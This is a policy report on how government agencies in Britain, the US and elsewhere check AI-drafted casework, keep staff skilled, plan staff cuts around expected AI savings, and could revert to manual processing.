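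The agency would take real summaries, remove or change one important fact in each, and mix them into reviewers' normal work. It would record whether reviewers noticed and withdraw each altered summary before anyone issued a decision. If a team reviews 1,000 summaries a month and 20 of them have planted faults, the agency will have 100 results in five months. If reviewers catch 50, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches half from one that catches a fifth. Half of the planted faults should be omissions, since an overall average could hide the fact that a team catches almost no omissions.

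Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers would come across faults more often, but there is no good evidence of this in casework yet. Punishing individuals for each miss could make staff change sound summaries to be safe. Telling reviewers what they missed is a better use of the results. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked feedback on their own and the AI's performance. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases.

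Giving officials more time to check is the simplest remedy but has the least direct evidence. None of these experiments gave officials different amounts of time to find the same faults. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers took about as long per question with a chatbot (37 seconds) as without one (38), so they were not spending extra time checking the suggestions. Longer deadlines might not change that if staff had no reason to doubt what they read. An agency that already plants errors could test whether more time helps, with little extra work, by giving some reviewers 10 minutes per summary and others 20, then comparing how many omissions each group found.

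## Whether staff keep and acquire the skill to do the work unaided

An agency that planted errors in its casework would learn how well its reviewers check today. Many of those reviewers learned the job by reading whole files and deciding claims themselves. How well the agency checks in five years will depend on whether they keep that skill and whether their replacements learn it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

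The classic argument for pessimism comes from a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reasons roughly as follows.

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over is harder than the ordinary job, because something has already gone wrong.
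3. Skill fades without use. Physical skills deteriorate, people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need, and they come to understand a process only by running it and seeing the results.
4. Watching is a poor substitute for practice. Even a motivated person can't attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An operator who has to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.
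5. The first operators of an automated plant cope because they used to run it by hand. Bainbridge feared that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have.

The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that such ironies remained.

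A model that drafts easy casework decisions well would leave case managers with the hard ones. A new case manager used to see dozens of claims in which arthritis limited someone's cooking on most days before she saw one in which two illnesses each limited it for part of the year. If a model drafts the easy decisions, she comes to the harder claim with much less experience.

The parallel isn't exact, because some plants fail within seconds, while a case manager has time to look up a rule she has forgotten. But she has to know that there is something to look up, and unlike a plant operator, she has no alarm to alert her when a summary leaves out Anne Marsh's hours of rest.

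### Rusty staff, untrained staff and departed experts

Experienced staff may get out of practice. Someone who decided claims for ten years and then approved AI drafts for two still knows what a good decision looks like, so a refresher course in deciding claims from complete case files should bring back much of the skill. There seems to be no figure for how long that takes in casework.

New staff may never learn to do the work unaided. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling" and recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. Staff who never learned need the full initial training rather than a refresher, and someone has to give it.

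Experts may also resign, retire or take redundancy. Training replacements is slow and takes up the time of the experts who remain.

State agencies called Disability Determination Services decide the medical side of disability claims for the US Social Security Administration (SSA), and their new examiners learn the work slowly. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025), new examiners typically train for a year, and it takes about two years before an office clears more cases because of them. Meanwhile, experienced examiners stop or reduce their own casework to teach them.

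From 2019 to 2023, an average of 19% of full-time examiners left each year. The number of experienced examiners fell by 11%, and the average time to process a claim rose from 121 to 219 days. The pandemic occurred during the same period, and the auditors report only that the changes coincided. Managers blamed the departures on uncompetitive pay and increasingly complex work, including files that can run to thousands of pages. An AI tool that made those files manageable might therefore help an agency keep its experts.

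Turnover also determines how soon most staff will have worked only with the tool. If 19% of examiners leave each year and all are equally likely to leave, only about 35% of those employed when the tool arrives will still be there five years later. In practice more would probably remain, because new recruits often leave first. VA OIG found that claims processors who resigned from VA had a median tenure of 10 to 12 months, just when they had become proficient.

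British asylum decision-makers have had much less preparation. The minister Eagle (2025) said in a written answer, *Home Office*, that the Home Office cut their initial training in 2023 from nine weeks to about three, with specialist training to follow. By 2026, according to another minister, the programme was nine weeks again. Tuckett found that decision-makers typically left after about 11 months. Retention may have improved since then. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a Home Office letter, gives an attrition rate of 22% for December 2025, about half the rate Tuckett reported.

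### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known measurement of skill after AI use comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres began using AI to detect possible growths during some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

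*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

Something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but that should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

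If AI did cause the fall, disuse doesn't explain it well, because the doctors were still doing some examinations without AI. They may instead have changed how they scanned the screen. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they watched colonoscopy videos with AI detection. A case manager could similarly get used to reading only the passages that a summary points to, and keep reading that way when there is no summary.

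*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
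|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since they were still using AI on other patients and the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the tool, may have paid it little attention and so never come to depend on it.

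The Norwegian trial's results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so they don't rule out a modest loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring. In that study, unaided detection held steady after AI arrived, but the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to have improved for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reports a search of the medical literature, cites direct evidence of deskilling only from the Polish study. Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed worry.

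### Learning a new task with AI

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger. Programmers are a fair comparison for new caseworkers because both learn a body of rules by applying it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly split 52 developers into two equal groups. Each developer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using a programming library (a set of ready-made code) that they had never used before. One group had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

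The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. This is the most worrying result for an agency, because finding errors in code is like checking a draft.

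How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Got the code, then asked questions to understand it** | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| **Had it write everything** | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
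| **Began with questions, then handed over the work** | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| **Had it find and fix errors repeatedly** | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a smaller effect in much larger groups. In their second experiment, 585 people worked through 11 fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5, and then did three more unaided. Those who had been given access solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. Among those given access, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65%, those who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they didn't use the AI solved 89%. In the first experiment, people who had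 been given access also skipped more of the final problems, but the difference in skipping was not significant in the second.

Each session took about 15 minutes, so warming up on 11 problems by hand may partly explain the result. Shen and Tamkin also tested people straight after the task. A caseworker has months to learn, colleagues to ask and a real claimant to think about. But she may spend those months accepting AI drafts, and neither experiment can show whether that matters more than these advantages.

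### What agencies know about their own staff

None of the Home Office, DWP, VA and Colorado evaluations compared caseworkers' unaided work before and after a long period with an AI tool, so claims work appears to have no measurements over time like those from colonoscopy. Years in the job are a poor substitute for testing caseworkers' skill, since the more experienced caseworkers in the Los Angeles chatbot trial did only slightly better than the rest.

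Asylum casework shows why an agency needs to measure staff skills before it introduces an AI tool, because skills there were already weak. By April 2023, only about 140 of 1,270 caseworkers were fully trained and working independently, according to the National Audit Office's *The asylum and protection transformation programme*. Tuckett reports that the Home Office quickly recruited over 800 decision-makers that year without assessing them against the skills the job requires.

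Between July 2019 and December 2020, the department met or narrowly missed its target of 75% satisfactory decisions. The share fell to 45% in the year to March 2024 and was 54% in the year to October 2025. When Tuckett surveyed decision-makers in July 2025, 38% had used the policy search tool but only 2% had used the summary tool. The summary tool can't have caused the earlier fall, but an inspector who first tested staff in 2027 could easily blame it for weaknesses that already existed.

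Semi-scripted interview guides are an older aid, and over 80% of the surveyed decision-makers found them helpful, especially where their training had left gaps. Inspectors found signs that staff using the scripts weren't always listening to applicants, and thought the need for scripts suggested that training wasn't teaching staff the core skills. The scripts probably improved some interviews that would otherwise have gone badly. They may also have made poor training easier to tolerate, and a summary tool could do the same.

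Since moving to a new case system, the Home Office had also been unable to tell its decision-making units how appeals had turned out, though it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. If Bainbridge is right that people learn a process by seeing the results of their actions, decision-makers lacked some of the feedback they needed to learn the work, whether or not they used AI.

### Skills that checking needs

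People can also learn from working with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. Shen and Tamkin cite several studies in which less experienced workers gained most from AI, but also two in which the gains did not last once people worked without it. A benefits agency could design its tool to build skill, for example by having a new case manager apply the "repeatedly" test herself before she sees a draft.

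Checking the AI's work gives staff practice in casework, provided they really do it. A case manager who compares every summary with the questionnaire reads as much evidence as her predecessors did, but one who approves claims from the summary alone gets no practice in reading the evidence.

Agencies can let some skills go. Nobody needs to stay good at finding a rule by leafing through a 417-page handbook. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax, whereas a person supervising AI has to read code, understand the concepts and find errors. A similar division for casework might look like this:

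| Skill | To check a model's work | To do the work without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Picking out what matters in medical evidence or a transcript** | Essential | Essential |
| **Knowing the rules and how they combine** | Essential | Essential |
| **Noticing that something is missing** | Essential | Essential |
| **Questioning a claimant** | Needed when the file leaves a doubt | Essential if the job includes interviews |
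| **Writing a decision from scratch** | Helps in recognising weak reasoning | Essential |
| **Finding rules and arranging papers by hand** | Rarely needed | Needed, and at speed |

A summary tool takes away practice in picking out what matters, which staff need to check its work, whereas a tool that arranges papers takes away only practice they can do without. For some tasks, it is harder to tell whether checkers need the practice. Managers of American disability examiners complained about a five-step analysis of whether a claimant's job skills would transfer to other work, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General reports that AI might ease the burden. But an examiner who had never done the analysis by hand would struggle to see where the software had gone wrong.

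### A test of unaided skill

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, having them practise on a simulator. Operators may welcome this, since at one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual. Agencies could build a simulator for caseworkers at little cost because they all have closed files. But the Polish doctors' results fell even though they regularly worked without AI, so handling a few cases a week by hand may not be enough.

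An agency could test whether its caseworkers keep the skill to work unaided by adapting the Norwegian design. Before launching a tool, it would ask a sample of caseworkers to decide closed cases without AI and within the normal time. Experts would already have agreed on the right decision in each case. The caseworkers would repeat the test with different cases of similar difficulty six months later and then every year. Testing a group that kept working without the tool would show whether the results would have changed anyway.

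The agency could randomly choose half its recruits to learn the job without the tool for their first six months. Both groups would then decide closed files unaided and check AI summaries with planted errors. If the recruits who had learned without the tool did no better at either task, the agency could safely give everyone the tool from the start.

The Home Office already has a scale for marking such a test. Its assessors score decisions from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 are satisfactory, 3 means at least one significant error, and 4 and 5 mean a more serious error. Many of these assessors' checks have proved unsatisfactory, so two assessors should mark each decision separately, without knowing how its writer had trained.

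If 54% of one group's decisions were satisfactory and 44% of the other's, the agency would need about 390 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 50 recruits in each group could produce those by deciding eight files each, though the test would need more people if some were much better than others. At the 42% attrition rate Tuckett reported, the agency would have to start with about 87 recruits in each group to have 50 left after a year. If the weakest left first, the average score would rise without anyone improving, so the agency should also compare each person's results with their own earlier ones.

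The test should record time as well as accuracy. A caseworker who still decides claims correctly but now takes twice as long has kept the judgment needed for checking, though she can do only half as many claims by hand.

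## Staff cuts justified by expected AI savings

How many caseworkers can still decide claims unaided depends on how many an agency employs and how it trains them. Officials sometimes give AI as the reason for cutting posts. More often, they lower the budget for another reason and then list AI as one way to stay within it. Other cuts are unrelated to AI, even if they happen while a department is introducing it. A cut that depends on AI relies on a forecast of time saved, which the agency could test before anyone leaves.

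In Britain, the clearest cases of officials linking smaller teams to AI are outside casework. In February 2026 the Treasury's second permanent secretary told MPs that AI was one way to get the same quality of policy advice from "a slightly smaller workforce", according to the National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026). DWP is automating parts of its human resources work. Civil Service World's *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026) criticises an "AI-enabled" restructure at the Department for Business and Trade. The Institute for Government, a think tank, lists plans to cut 1,500 jobs there, but it is unclear how many of those jobs depend on AI. The department's evaluation of Copilot had found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity, so it would need better evidence to justify removing posts.

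### The £45 billion estimate

British ministers' largest claim about savings comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), which estimated in January that digitising the public sector could save £45 billion a year. In a television interview on 13 March, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government could save that amount if it embraced AI. Asked how many government employees could lose their jobs to AI, Kyle replied that the headcount "will go down", though not to an "arbitrary overall figure", according to Heart's *'Almost certain' civil service staff numbers will be cut* (2025).

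The minister Feryal Clark explained the method later, in a letter dated 10 April that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 25 April. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that, according to the letter, about £36 billion would come from simplifying and automating services, £4 billion from moving people to cheaper online channels and £6 billion from reducing fraud and error. These add up to £46 billion rather than £45 billion, presumably because of rounding.

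Officials analysed central government, the NHS and the police, then scaled the results up to the whole public sector. The estimate therefore assumes that services they didn't study, such as councils, could save at a similar rate. Clark called the estimate of £36 billion in potential savings conservative and gave an upper figure of £72 billion, but set no date for achieving either and said departments still had to work out what the projects would cost.

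Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee in March 2025 that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy gains early on, then many small ones that would each take a lot of work.

The whole public sector spent £260 billion on staff in 2024–25. The estimated £36 billion saving would be about 14% of that if it all came from pay, but much of it need not. For example, if DWP saved half an hour on Anne Marsh's claim and a case manager used the time to phone her and ask how long she rests after walking, the service would improve and no post would be cut. The estimate supports the general idea that technology could save a great deal of work, but a benefits office can't use it to work out how many case managers it needs.

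### From a 16% budget cut to 40,000 jobs

The cut that departments have agreed to make has a different origin. In the June 2025 Spending Review, they agreed to reduce their administration budgets by 16% by 2029–30. Markson (2026) reports in *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* that the stated aim was to shift day-to-day spending from central government to the services people use. Most departments, including DWP and the Home Office, have a target of 15%, while HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, has a target of 17%.

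The job figure comes from the Institute for Government, which worked it out in four steps.

1. Pay will probably rise by 0.5% a year faster than prices, so departments have to cut staff by more than 16% to save 16%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, put the necessary cut at 18%.
2. Administration budgets include £11.2 billion for staff.
3. Dividing that by the cost of a typical civil servant gives the number of people these budgets pay for. At a median salary of £35,680, plus pension and national insurance, each person costs about £50,000, which implies about 222,000 people. At £49,055, the median in a typical core department, the number is about 161,000.
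4. Eighteen per cent of those totals is 40,000 or 29,000 jobs.

The widely quoted 40,000 is therefore the top of a range, and the think tank expects the true number of staff covered to be between the two totals.

Departments expect AI to help them manage with less money. Digital technology and AI are a common theme in HM Treasury's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025). The technology department judged those plans credible taken together, as long as departments kept investing in digital work. Governments set similar savings targets before they had generative AI. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, the 2021 Spending Review planned savings of 5% over three years, the same size as the overall savings planned in 2025.

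Administration budgets pay for policy advice and business support, so the 16% cut does not fall mainly on people who decide claims. But support teams may include the people who train caseworkers, analyse errors and test new tools. A department could keep every case manager and still lose much of its ability to find out whether they notice the model's mistakes.

### The National Audit Office on workforce plans

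All 17 main departments plan to save money on their workforce between 2026–27 and 2028–29. Most expect the savings to come from AI and other digital tools, along with less consultancy and more shared services. The National Audit Office found in July 2026 that the published plans don't explain how departments arrived at the savings. Without a breakdown, nobody outside a department can tell how many posts depend on AI working as hoped, and Parliament can't later check whether it did.

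The auditors also describe earlier forecasts that went wrong. The prison and probation service underestimated the staff it needed to supervise offenders' sentences by about 34%, or 5,400 full-time posts, and has since catalogued how long each probation task takes. Police planners assumed that recruits would be half as effective as experienced officers in their first year and fully effective by their third, which the auditors considered optimistic. Neither forecast involved AI, but forecasting AI savings also requires knowing how long people take to do the work.

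The auditors say the risks of AI include over-reliance on automated systems, loss of institutional knowledge and fewer chances for new recruits to learn on the job. They expect staff to need more skill in judgement and oversight as routine tasks disappear. They also warn that departments may be missing savings because they haven't thought through how AI could change their work. The Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, told MPs in June 2026 that workforce plans didn't yet take enough account of AI.

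The auditors ask departments whether they have defined their critical skills. A benefits agency could list the ability to find omissions in a summary as one of these skills, count the staff who have it and decide how many it must keep.

### Growth at the tax authority and the new government's plans

HMRC's headcount, including the Valuation Office, grew by 4,570 in 2025 because it was recruiting people to check that taxpayers pay what they owe. Yet it has the largest day-to-day efficiency target of any department, 13.1% by 2028–29. A department can automate some work while hiring for other work, so a savings target alone doesn't show which staff it will cut. HMRC also expects productivity to dip at first, because experienced staff must leave their own cases to train the recruits. Its digital academy can retrain people whose jobs disappear.

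The civil service as a whole was also still growing. It employed 555,000 people at the end of 2025, the most since 2006. Civil Service World's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (2026) reported that staffing was at its highest since 2005 when part-timers were counted as fractions of a post. These figures don't rule out losses in particular teams, but they show that AI had not led to a smaller civil service by mid-2026.

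Andy Burnham's government, which took office in the summer of 2026, has given devolution as another reason for shrinking the civil service. In a policy paper, it envisages "a smaller and more strategic civil service" as powers move to regional mayors, according to Dunton (2026), in *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget*. Posts that devolution moves to the regions are not AI savings, although a future minister could easily count the two together. In November the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, said that the civil service of tomorrow "must look very different" (Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*).

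The evidence behind the savings may be getting harder to see. In October 2026, the Institute for Government asked the chancellor to publish as much detail on savings as the last government had, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*.

### Staffing at the Department for Work and Pensions

DWP's headcount rose by 1,385 in 2025, but that figure covers all staff, so it doesn't show whether the department has more people deciding PIP claims. DWP has also promised up to 3,000 more counter-fraud staff. Its savings target for day-to-day spending is 3% by 2028–29, much smaller than HMRC's.

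There is no sign so far that DWP has removed case managers because of AI. But the department told the National Audit Office that it is trying to reflect in its long-term planning how automation will affect the size of its workforce, as well as roles and skills. That is sensible, but hard to reconcile with DWP's assurance to Parliament that AI "will never replace the role of our colleagues". DWP could resolve this by publishing how many case managers it expects to need in 2029 and how much of the change it attributes to AI.

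DWP staff say they are already short of people. In a PCS union survey published in November 2026, 76.6% of the 4,744 DWP members who responded said there were not enough staff, according to Disability News Service. One respondent wrote that "more mistakes are being made across the office due to time pressures". Another, at a jobcentre, said staff were handling more cases by phone or sending people to online services, which worked less well for claimants with disabilities or low literacy.

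PCS represents over 40,000 DWP workers, so fewer than 12% answered, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The union also has an interest in arguing for more staff. DWP replied that it keeps workloads and resourcing under review, and that most staff had said in the civil service's survey that they felt valued. It did not directly dispute the shortage in that statement.

The union's findings are not evidence that anyone has lost a job because of AI, and the article about them doesn't mention AI. But when DWP jobcentres have too few staff for their caseloads, they may shorten a first meeting with a claimant from 50 minutes to 30. If managers treat the time for checking AI summaries the same way, it will be one of the first things they cut in a busy month.

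### Reductions in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shrank by about a quarter between January and May 2025, from roughly 103,000 people to 77,000, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. Many left under the Trump administration's government-wide resignation offer. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House subcommittee that better IT and the AI boom would help the agency keep collecting tax. He was therefore citing AI as reassurance about the effects of the cut rather than as the reason for it.

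The cut also removed people the agency needed to make good on that reassurance. The Government Accountability Office found that staff reductions had removed 63 IRS employees who worked on AI, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. The agency had 126 active uses of AI at the time. The auditors warned that the losses weakened its capacity to build and deploy new tools. The losses probably also weakened its capacity to test the tools it already had.

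In February 2025 the Social Security Administration announced a target of 50,000 staff, down from about 57,000. It said the cuts would reduce management and functions that don't serve the public directly, so the original reason wasn't AI. Frank Bisignano, who became commissioner that May, then promised a digital-first agency. The target doesn't cover the disability examiners, who work for the states.

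VA said in July 2025 that it expected to lose nearly 30,000 staff by the end of September, mainly through resignations, retirements and normal turnover. It had dropped an earlier plan to cut around 80,000. VA didn't use AI to justify this reduction either. It exempted posts it considered critical to its mission from the resignation and early retirement offers, which is the clearest protection for experts in any of these plans.

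FedTech reports that automation helped to cut VA's average claims processing time from 141 days to 81. VA put its accuracy at 94% per medical issue, but at 83% for whole claims. The two figures are consistent if a typical claim has three issues and mistakes occur independently, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is about 0.83. A manager who used the 94% to argue that a team needed fewer reviewers would overlook that about one claim in six contains a mistake. Without earlier accuracy figures measured the same way, nobody can tell whether faster processing made accuracy worse.

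One American agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, has clearly assigned staff to follow up what its models find. It runs federal health insurance programmes, receives 4 to 5 million claims a day and has roughly 500 fraud investigators. Its models pick out suspicious bills, and investigators, lawyers and inspectors spend hours together on the riskiest cases.

### Canada and New Zealand

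Canada's November 2026 budget includes $1 billion for adopting AI across government, while the public service remains on course to shrink by 10% by 2029, according to Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. Ottawa set the reduction before it announced this money, so AI looks more like a way to cope with the cut than the reason for it. Veterans Affairs Canada has permanent funding for about 300 staff, as described earlier, so a shrinking government can still protect the people who decide particular claims.

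New Zealand's finance minister, Nicola Willis, linked budget cuts to technology more openly. She announced plans to remove almost 9,000 public service posts by mid-2029 and cut most agencies' operating budgets, starting with 2% in the coming year. According to interest.co.nz, the falling budgets are meant to "drive progress" on merging agencies, digitising customer-facing and back-office work, and returning staff numbers to "historical norms". The government is cutting budgets to make agencies digitise, without waiting for digitisation to produce savings.

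### Who leaves in an exit scheme

British departments expected over 8,500 people to leave under exit schemes by March 2027, at a cost of £536 million, or about £63,000 per person, according to the National Audit Office. These departures are less than a third of the lower estimate of job cuts, 29,000, so more schemes are likely.

Most known departures have been in departments that do little casework on benefits or asylum. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* reports that voluntary exits quadrupled in 2025–26, with the highest numbers at the environment department, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office. The Institute for Government's list of departments running exit schemes didn't include DWP or the Home Office, but departments don't have to announce their schemes.

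A voluntary departure scheme can cut a larger share of an office's experts than of its staff overall. Suppose an office has 100 case managers, including 20 experts whom colleagues rely on for difficult claims. The scheme lets ten people leave with a payment. If everyone were equally likely to go, the office would lose about two experts. But experts may be closer to retirement, qualify for larger payments or find other work more easily. If each expert is three times as likely to leave as each non-expert, the office will lose about four experts, or about 20% of them, while cutting its staff by 10%.

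The National Audit Office says one of the main challenges of schemes that pay people to leave is keeping the best staff while poorer performers go. In its guidance, it also asks employers to plan exits around the skills they will need, partly to avoid having to replace people they have paid to leave.

Nine British departments and public bodies are piloting "mutually agreed exits", which can apply when someone lacks the skills their role will need. A case manager who is excellent at reading medical evidence but slow with a new tool might seem to qualify, although she may be the most likely to notice what the tool leaves out. The Cabinet Office approves every application, so it could ask whether the person leaving is one of the few who can check a model's work.

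### Protection for checking in each plan

None of these reduction plans is known to reserve posts for checking AI output. They differ in whether they protect experts and whether the cuts come before evidence of the expected savings.

| Plan | Role of AI | Protection for experts | Order of cuts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK administration budgets** | One of several ways to meet the target | Guidance on keeping good staff | Target and date set first |
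| **DWP** | Automating HR; no known cuts to case managers | None known | Headcount rose in 2025 |
| **HMRC** | Savings expected alongside recruitment | Retraining when jobs disappear | Hiring while it automates |
| **Business and Trade** | "AI-enabled" restructure | None known | Copilot evaluation found no robust productivity gain |
| **IRS** | A reassurance after the cut | None known; lost 63 staff working on AI | Cut first |
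| **Social Security** | Digital plans promised later | None known | Target set first |
| **Veterans Affairs** | Not the stated reason | Critical posts exempt from exit offers | Cut didn't depend on AI savings |
| **Canada** | Funded alongside the cut | None known across government | Target set before the new funding |

Some of these agencies may have internal plans that protect reviewers. Publishing any such plans would take little effort and would make the agencies' assurances about human decisions more convincing.

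### The case for cutting first

Waiting for proof of savings before cutting budgets also has problems. Small time savings tend to disappear into the working day, as they did for some of the Copilot users at Business and Trade. Managers whose budgets are safe have little reason to use that time to cut spending, or to look for savings that would mean losing their own teams. A smaller budget forces them to decide which forms, approvals and duplicate records they can do without. Alex Thomas takes roughly this position in *Rachel Reeves's civil service cuts must be a spur for reform*, written for the Institute for Government, and supports the then chancellor's decision to set a savings target rather than a headcount target. A savings target lets a department keep an expensive expert and save on something else.

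The argument is strongest for work that an agency could stop doing. If DWP no longer needs someone to retype a form, it can establish that without a year of trials. It is weaker for reading evidence, because the agency still has to do that work and can't immediately see when people do it badly.

### How a cut can hide a failed forecast

The example office handles 10,000 claims a week, with two hours' work on each and about 570 staff. Managers expect an AI tool to save 20% of the time, so they cut 114 posts. The remaining 456 people have 96 minutes per claim. With the tool, each claim takes 95 minutes if nobody checks its summaries and 110 if someone checks them properly.

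If staff do all the checks, they need 110 minutes per claim and fall behind by about 1,300 claims a week, but they keep up if they skip the checks. A year later, the agency would find that claims take 95 minutes and conclude that the forecast was right, even though the cut would have produced that result by removing the time for checking.

If the forecast is correct, keeping all 570 people for a year while measuring the tool would cost about £5.7 million more in pay, at £50,000 for each of the 114 posts. But paying 114 people £63,000 each to leave would cost about £7.2 million, which the agency would take about 15 months to recover through lower pay costs. Waiting the extra year looks like a reasonable precaution unless the agency is already very confident about the saving.

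Governments that budget for the savings in advance also have fewer options if the tool falls short. They would then have to choose between adding money to budgets and accepting worse services than promised, according to Civil Service World's *Promising to do more with less has obvious attractions*. At the November 2025 Budget, ministers asked British departments for another £2.8 billion of savings in 2028–29 without saying where the savings would come from. The Institute for Government called this a "cart-before-the-horse approach".

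An agency could avoid most of this by leaving vacancies unfilled while it measures the savings. Civil service turnover was 6.9% in the latest figures, its lowest in five years. At that rate, a department that replaced nobody would shrink by about 19% in three years, slightly more than the cut administration budgets require, without paying anyone to leave. If the savings didn't appear, it could start recruiting again. But a general freeze would work badly in casework, where turnover has often been much higher and the agency would soon have no trainees. It would be better to decide team by team, and to leave a post empty only after the remaining staff have met their deadlines with every check done.

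## Whether agencies could go back to working by hand

Caseworkers working "by hand" would still have computers, phones and electronic files. An agency that leaves posts empty while it measures a tool's savings can recruit again if the savings don't appear, but recruits take time to become useful, and claims keep arriving while they learn. How easily an agency could stop using a tool depends on how long the change would take, what it would cost, and what harm claimants would suffer in the meantime.

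An agency's dependence on AI is irreversible if the agency could stop using it only at a cost or delay that it would not accept. But what an agency will accept can change. Managers who would never choose a six-month backlog may have to accept one if a court orders them to switch the tool off. Estimating the time, cost and harm involved in stopping is therefore more useful than arguing about whether dependence has become irreversible.

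### Outages, withdrawn models and unsound tools

The reason for stopping makes a large difference to the work that follows.

| | Short outage | Model or supplier withdrawn | Tool proved unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely notice** | None | Often weeks or months | Little, if a court or auditor forces the decision |
| **New cases** | Staff do the urgent ones and the rest wait | Staff work by hand until a replacement passes its tests | Staff work by hand, perhaps for good |
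| **Past cases** | No change | No change | Staff must find and recheck those the fault affected |
| **Best preparation** | People who can change tasks at once | Closed cases with known answers, to test a replacement | Expert caseworkers and the original documents |

DWP's letter scanner is fairly safe from a supplier's withdrawal because its model, BART, is free to download and the department can keep its copy. The Home Office's asylum tools are more exposed because they ran on GPT-4o, a commercial model that its supplier can retire when it chooses.

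Replacing an unsound tool fixes only future cases. Suppose the Home Office discovered that its summaries often left out threats made after the applicant had fled, and that decision-makers had used those summaries in 20,000 cases. In the 2024 pilot, staff without the tool spent about 72 minutes on a transcript. Rereading 20,000 transcripts at that speed would take 24,000 hours, or about 15 people for a year. The department could reduce this by starting with the refusals. It would still need staff who can recognise an important threat, and it would probably need the same staff for new claims.

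### Reading 25,000 letters a day

DWP's scanner reads about 25,000 documents a day. If a person needed three minutes to read each one and decide whether the writer was in danger, a day's post would take 1,250 hours, or about 170 full-time staff working 7.4 hours a day. At six minutes each, it would take about 340. Both reading times are assumptions. If holidays and sickness meant staff were available on only 80% of working days, DWP would have to employ about 210 people at three minutes a document, or 420 at six.

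At roughly £50,000 per person, the typical cost used earlier for a civil servant, 170 staff would cost £8.5 million a year. Time could be a bigger problem. If recruitment took three months and training one month, 2.1 million letters would build up over about 85 working days. The new staff could then keep up with each day's post but would have no time for the backlog. Clearing it over the next 85 days would take another 170 people.

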